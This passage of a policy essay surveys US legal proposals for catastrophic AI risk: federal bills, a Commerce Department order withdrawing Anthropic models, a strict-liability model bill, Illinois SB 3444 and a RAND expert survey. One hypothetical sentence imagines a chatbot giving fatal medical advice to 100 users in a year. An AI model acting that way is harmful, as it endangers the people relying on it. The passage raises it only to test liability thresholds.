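In October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the bill would let officials block a model only if they first showed a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If experts disagree about whether a model has a 0.01% or a 10% chance of causing a disaster, whoever has the burden of proof will often lose, and it is hard to prove that either risk is "imminent". Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic called the part that would override state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

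An older Senate proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would ban any advanced model whose developer refused to take part in a federal testing programme. The developer would also face a penalty of at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The other American bills set a maximum penalty instead, so a lenient judge can impose far less. But the offence is still a failure to cooperate, so a company that took part in the tests and did badly could avoid the penalty.

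Even without these bills, the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the resulting arrangement as licensing in practice, although an executive order that month disclaimed any licensing requirement.

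The order to Anthropic was a restraint based on risk, more like quarantine than punishment. Export controls limit what a company may supply, and to whom, whether or not it has done anything wrong. Still, such a restraint can cost a company much more than a fine. If a developer with $30 billion in annual revenue lost a tenth of its sales for those 19 days, it would forgo about $156 million, more than 50 times New York's highest fine for a single violation. The case for a restraint is that it can prevent the harm, which a fine for a missing document cannot do. But a company in Anthropic's position needs to know what it must change to have the order lifted, and officials need to explain their decision well enough for a court to review it.

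### Liability after a catastrophe

Other proposals concern who should pay once a catastrophe has happened. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published a model bill for state legislatures in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable if their models caused any of the following:

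- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage.

If several frontier developers contributed to a model, victims could recover full damages from any one of them, and the developers would divide the cost. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes involving the model or versions derived from it. Users and businesses that deploy models would be exempt from this liability, though not from other laws. Contracts that made them cover the developer's share would be void. The state attorney general could also seek penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no limit for harm to critical infrastructure.

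In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the institute argues that frontier AI should be classed with blasting and toxic chemicals as an activity that stays dangerous even with safeguards. It adds that victims can't realistically prove negligence when the developer holds the evidence about a model's design and training.

Dogwood's $4 billion safeguard shows why the second argument matters. Under perfect negligence law, Dogwood would buy it to avoid an expected loss of $5 billion. But if Dogwood thinks its victims have less than an 80% chance of proving that it should have bought the safeguard, its expected loss falls below $4 billion, and it won't. Strict liability would make it much easier for the victims to win, but Dogwood still wouldn't buy the safeguard, because it couldn't pay for the whole disaster. The institute's own findings describe harms that no victim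 or deployer could absorb or insure against, yet the bill doesn't require developers to carry insurance or set money aside.

The thresholds also have an odd effect, because deaths and injuries count whether they come from a single event or add up over twelve months across all of a developer's models. If a chatbot with a billion users gave fatal medical advice to 100 of them in a year, its developer could be strictly liable for a "catastrophic" harm, even though each death was a separate incident. Yet Birch would owe nothing, because its worm hurt nobody. In a published commentary, LawAI, a legal research institute, supports SB 1047's penalties for breaking safety rules and argues that developers should also be strictly liable for the harm.

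An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would instead limit developers' liability. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a developer would not be liable for a critical harm, such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had followed the protocol before release. State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill in February 2026, and OpenAI supported it, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. Critics thought it unusually permissive. The state senate sent it back to a committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444*.

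The best argument for the bill is that immunity is a much larger incentive to publish a plan and follow it than a $1 million fine. For Dogwood, immunity could be worth the $5 billion it otherwise expects to lose. The bill would also spare companies some duplication, since they could qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or agreeing to let a federal agency test their models.

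But that $5 billion was also Dogwood's reason for buying the safeguard. Under the bill, Dogwood could gain immunity by publishing two documents and following the first, which need not mention the safeguard. The bill would also bring back the awareness paradox from criminal law, because a developer that had carelessly convinced itself that its model was safe would keep its immunity. Its victims, who could have sued for negligence under ordinary law, would get nothing from it.

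### RAND's survey of legal measures

The research organisation RAND asked 24 American specialists in AI technology and policy which legal measures would be most likely to prevent an AI catastrophe. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports the results of this Delphi study. Over three rounds in January and February 2025, the panel assessed how desirable and feasible 11 categories of measures were.

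The experts weren't very optimistic about most of the categories, and by the end they doubted the feasibility of most of them more than they had at the start. They thought the most promising were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. The least promising were mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may develop AI. The experts thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues therefore recommend measures that don't need Congress, such as well-designed disclosure programmes and safe harbours that protect researchers from legal trouble.

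The panel's ranking supports the states' decision to begin with disclosure and counts against a federal charge on expected harm. But a measure can rank badly either because it wouldn't work or because politicians won't pass it, and judgements about what politicians will pass go out of date quickly. The panel was small, and it finished before any of the three state laws existed and more than a year before the break-ins of 2026. Since then, Illinois has made annual audits compulsory and the Commerce Department has forced a company to withdraw two models, so the political obstacles were smaller than the experts thought.
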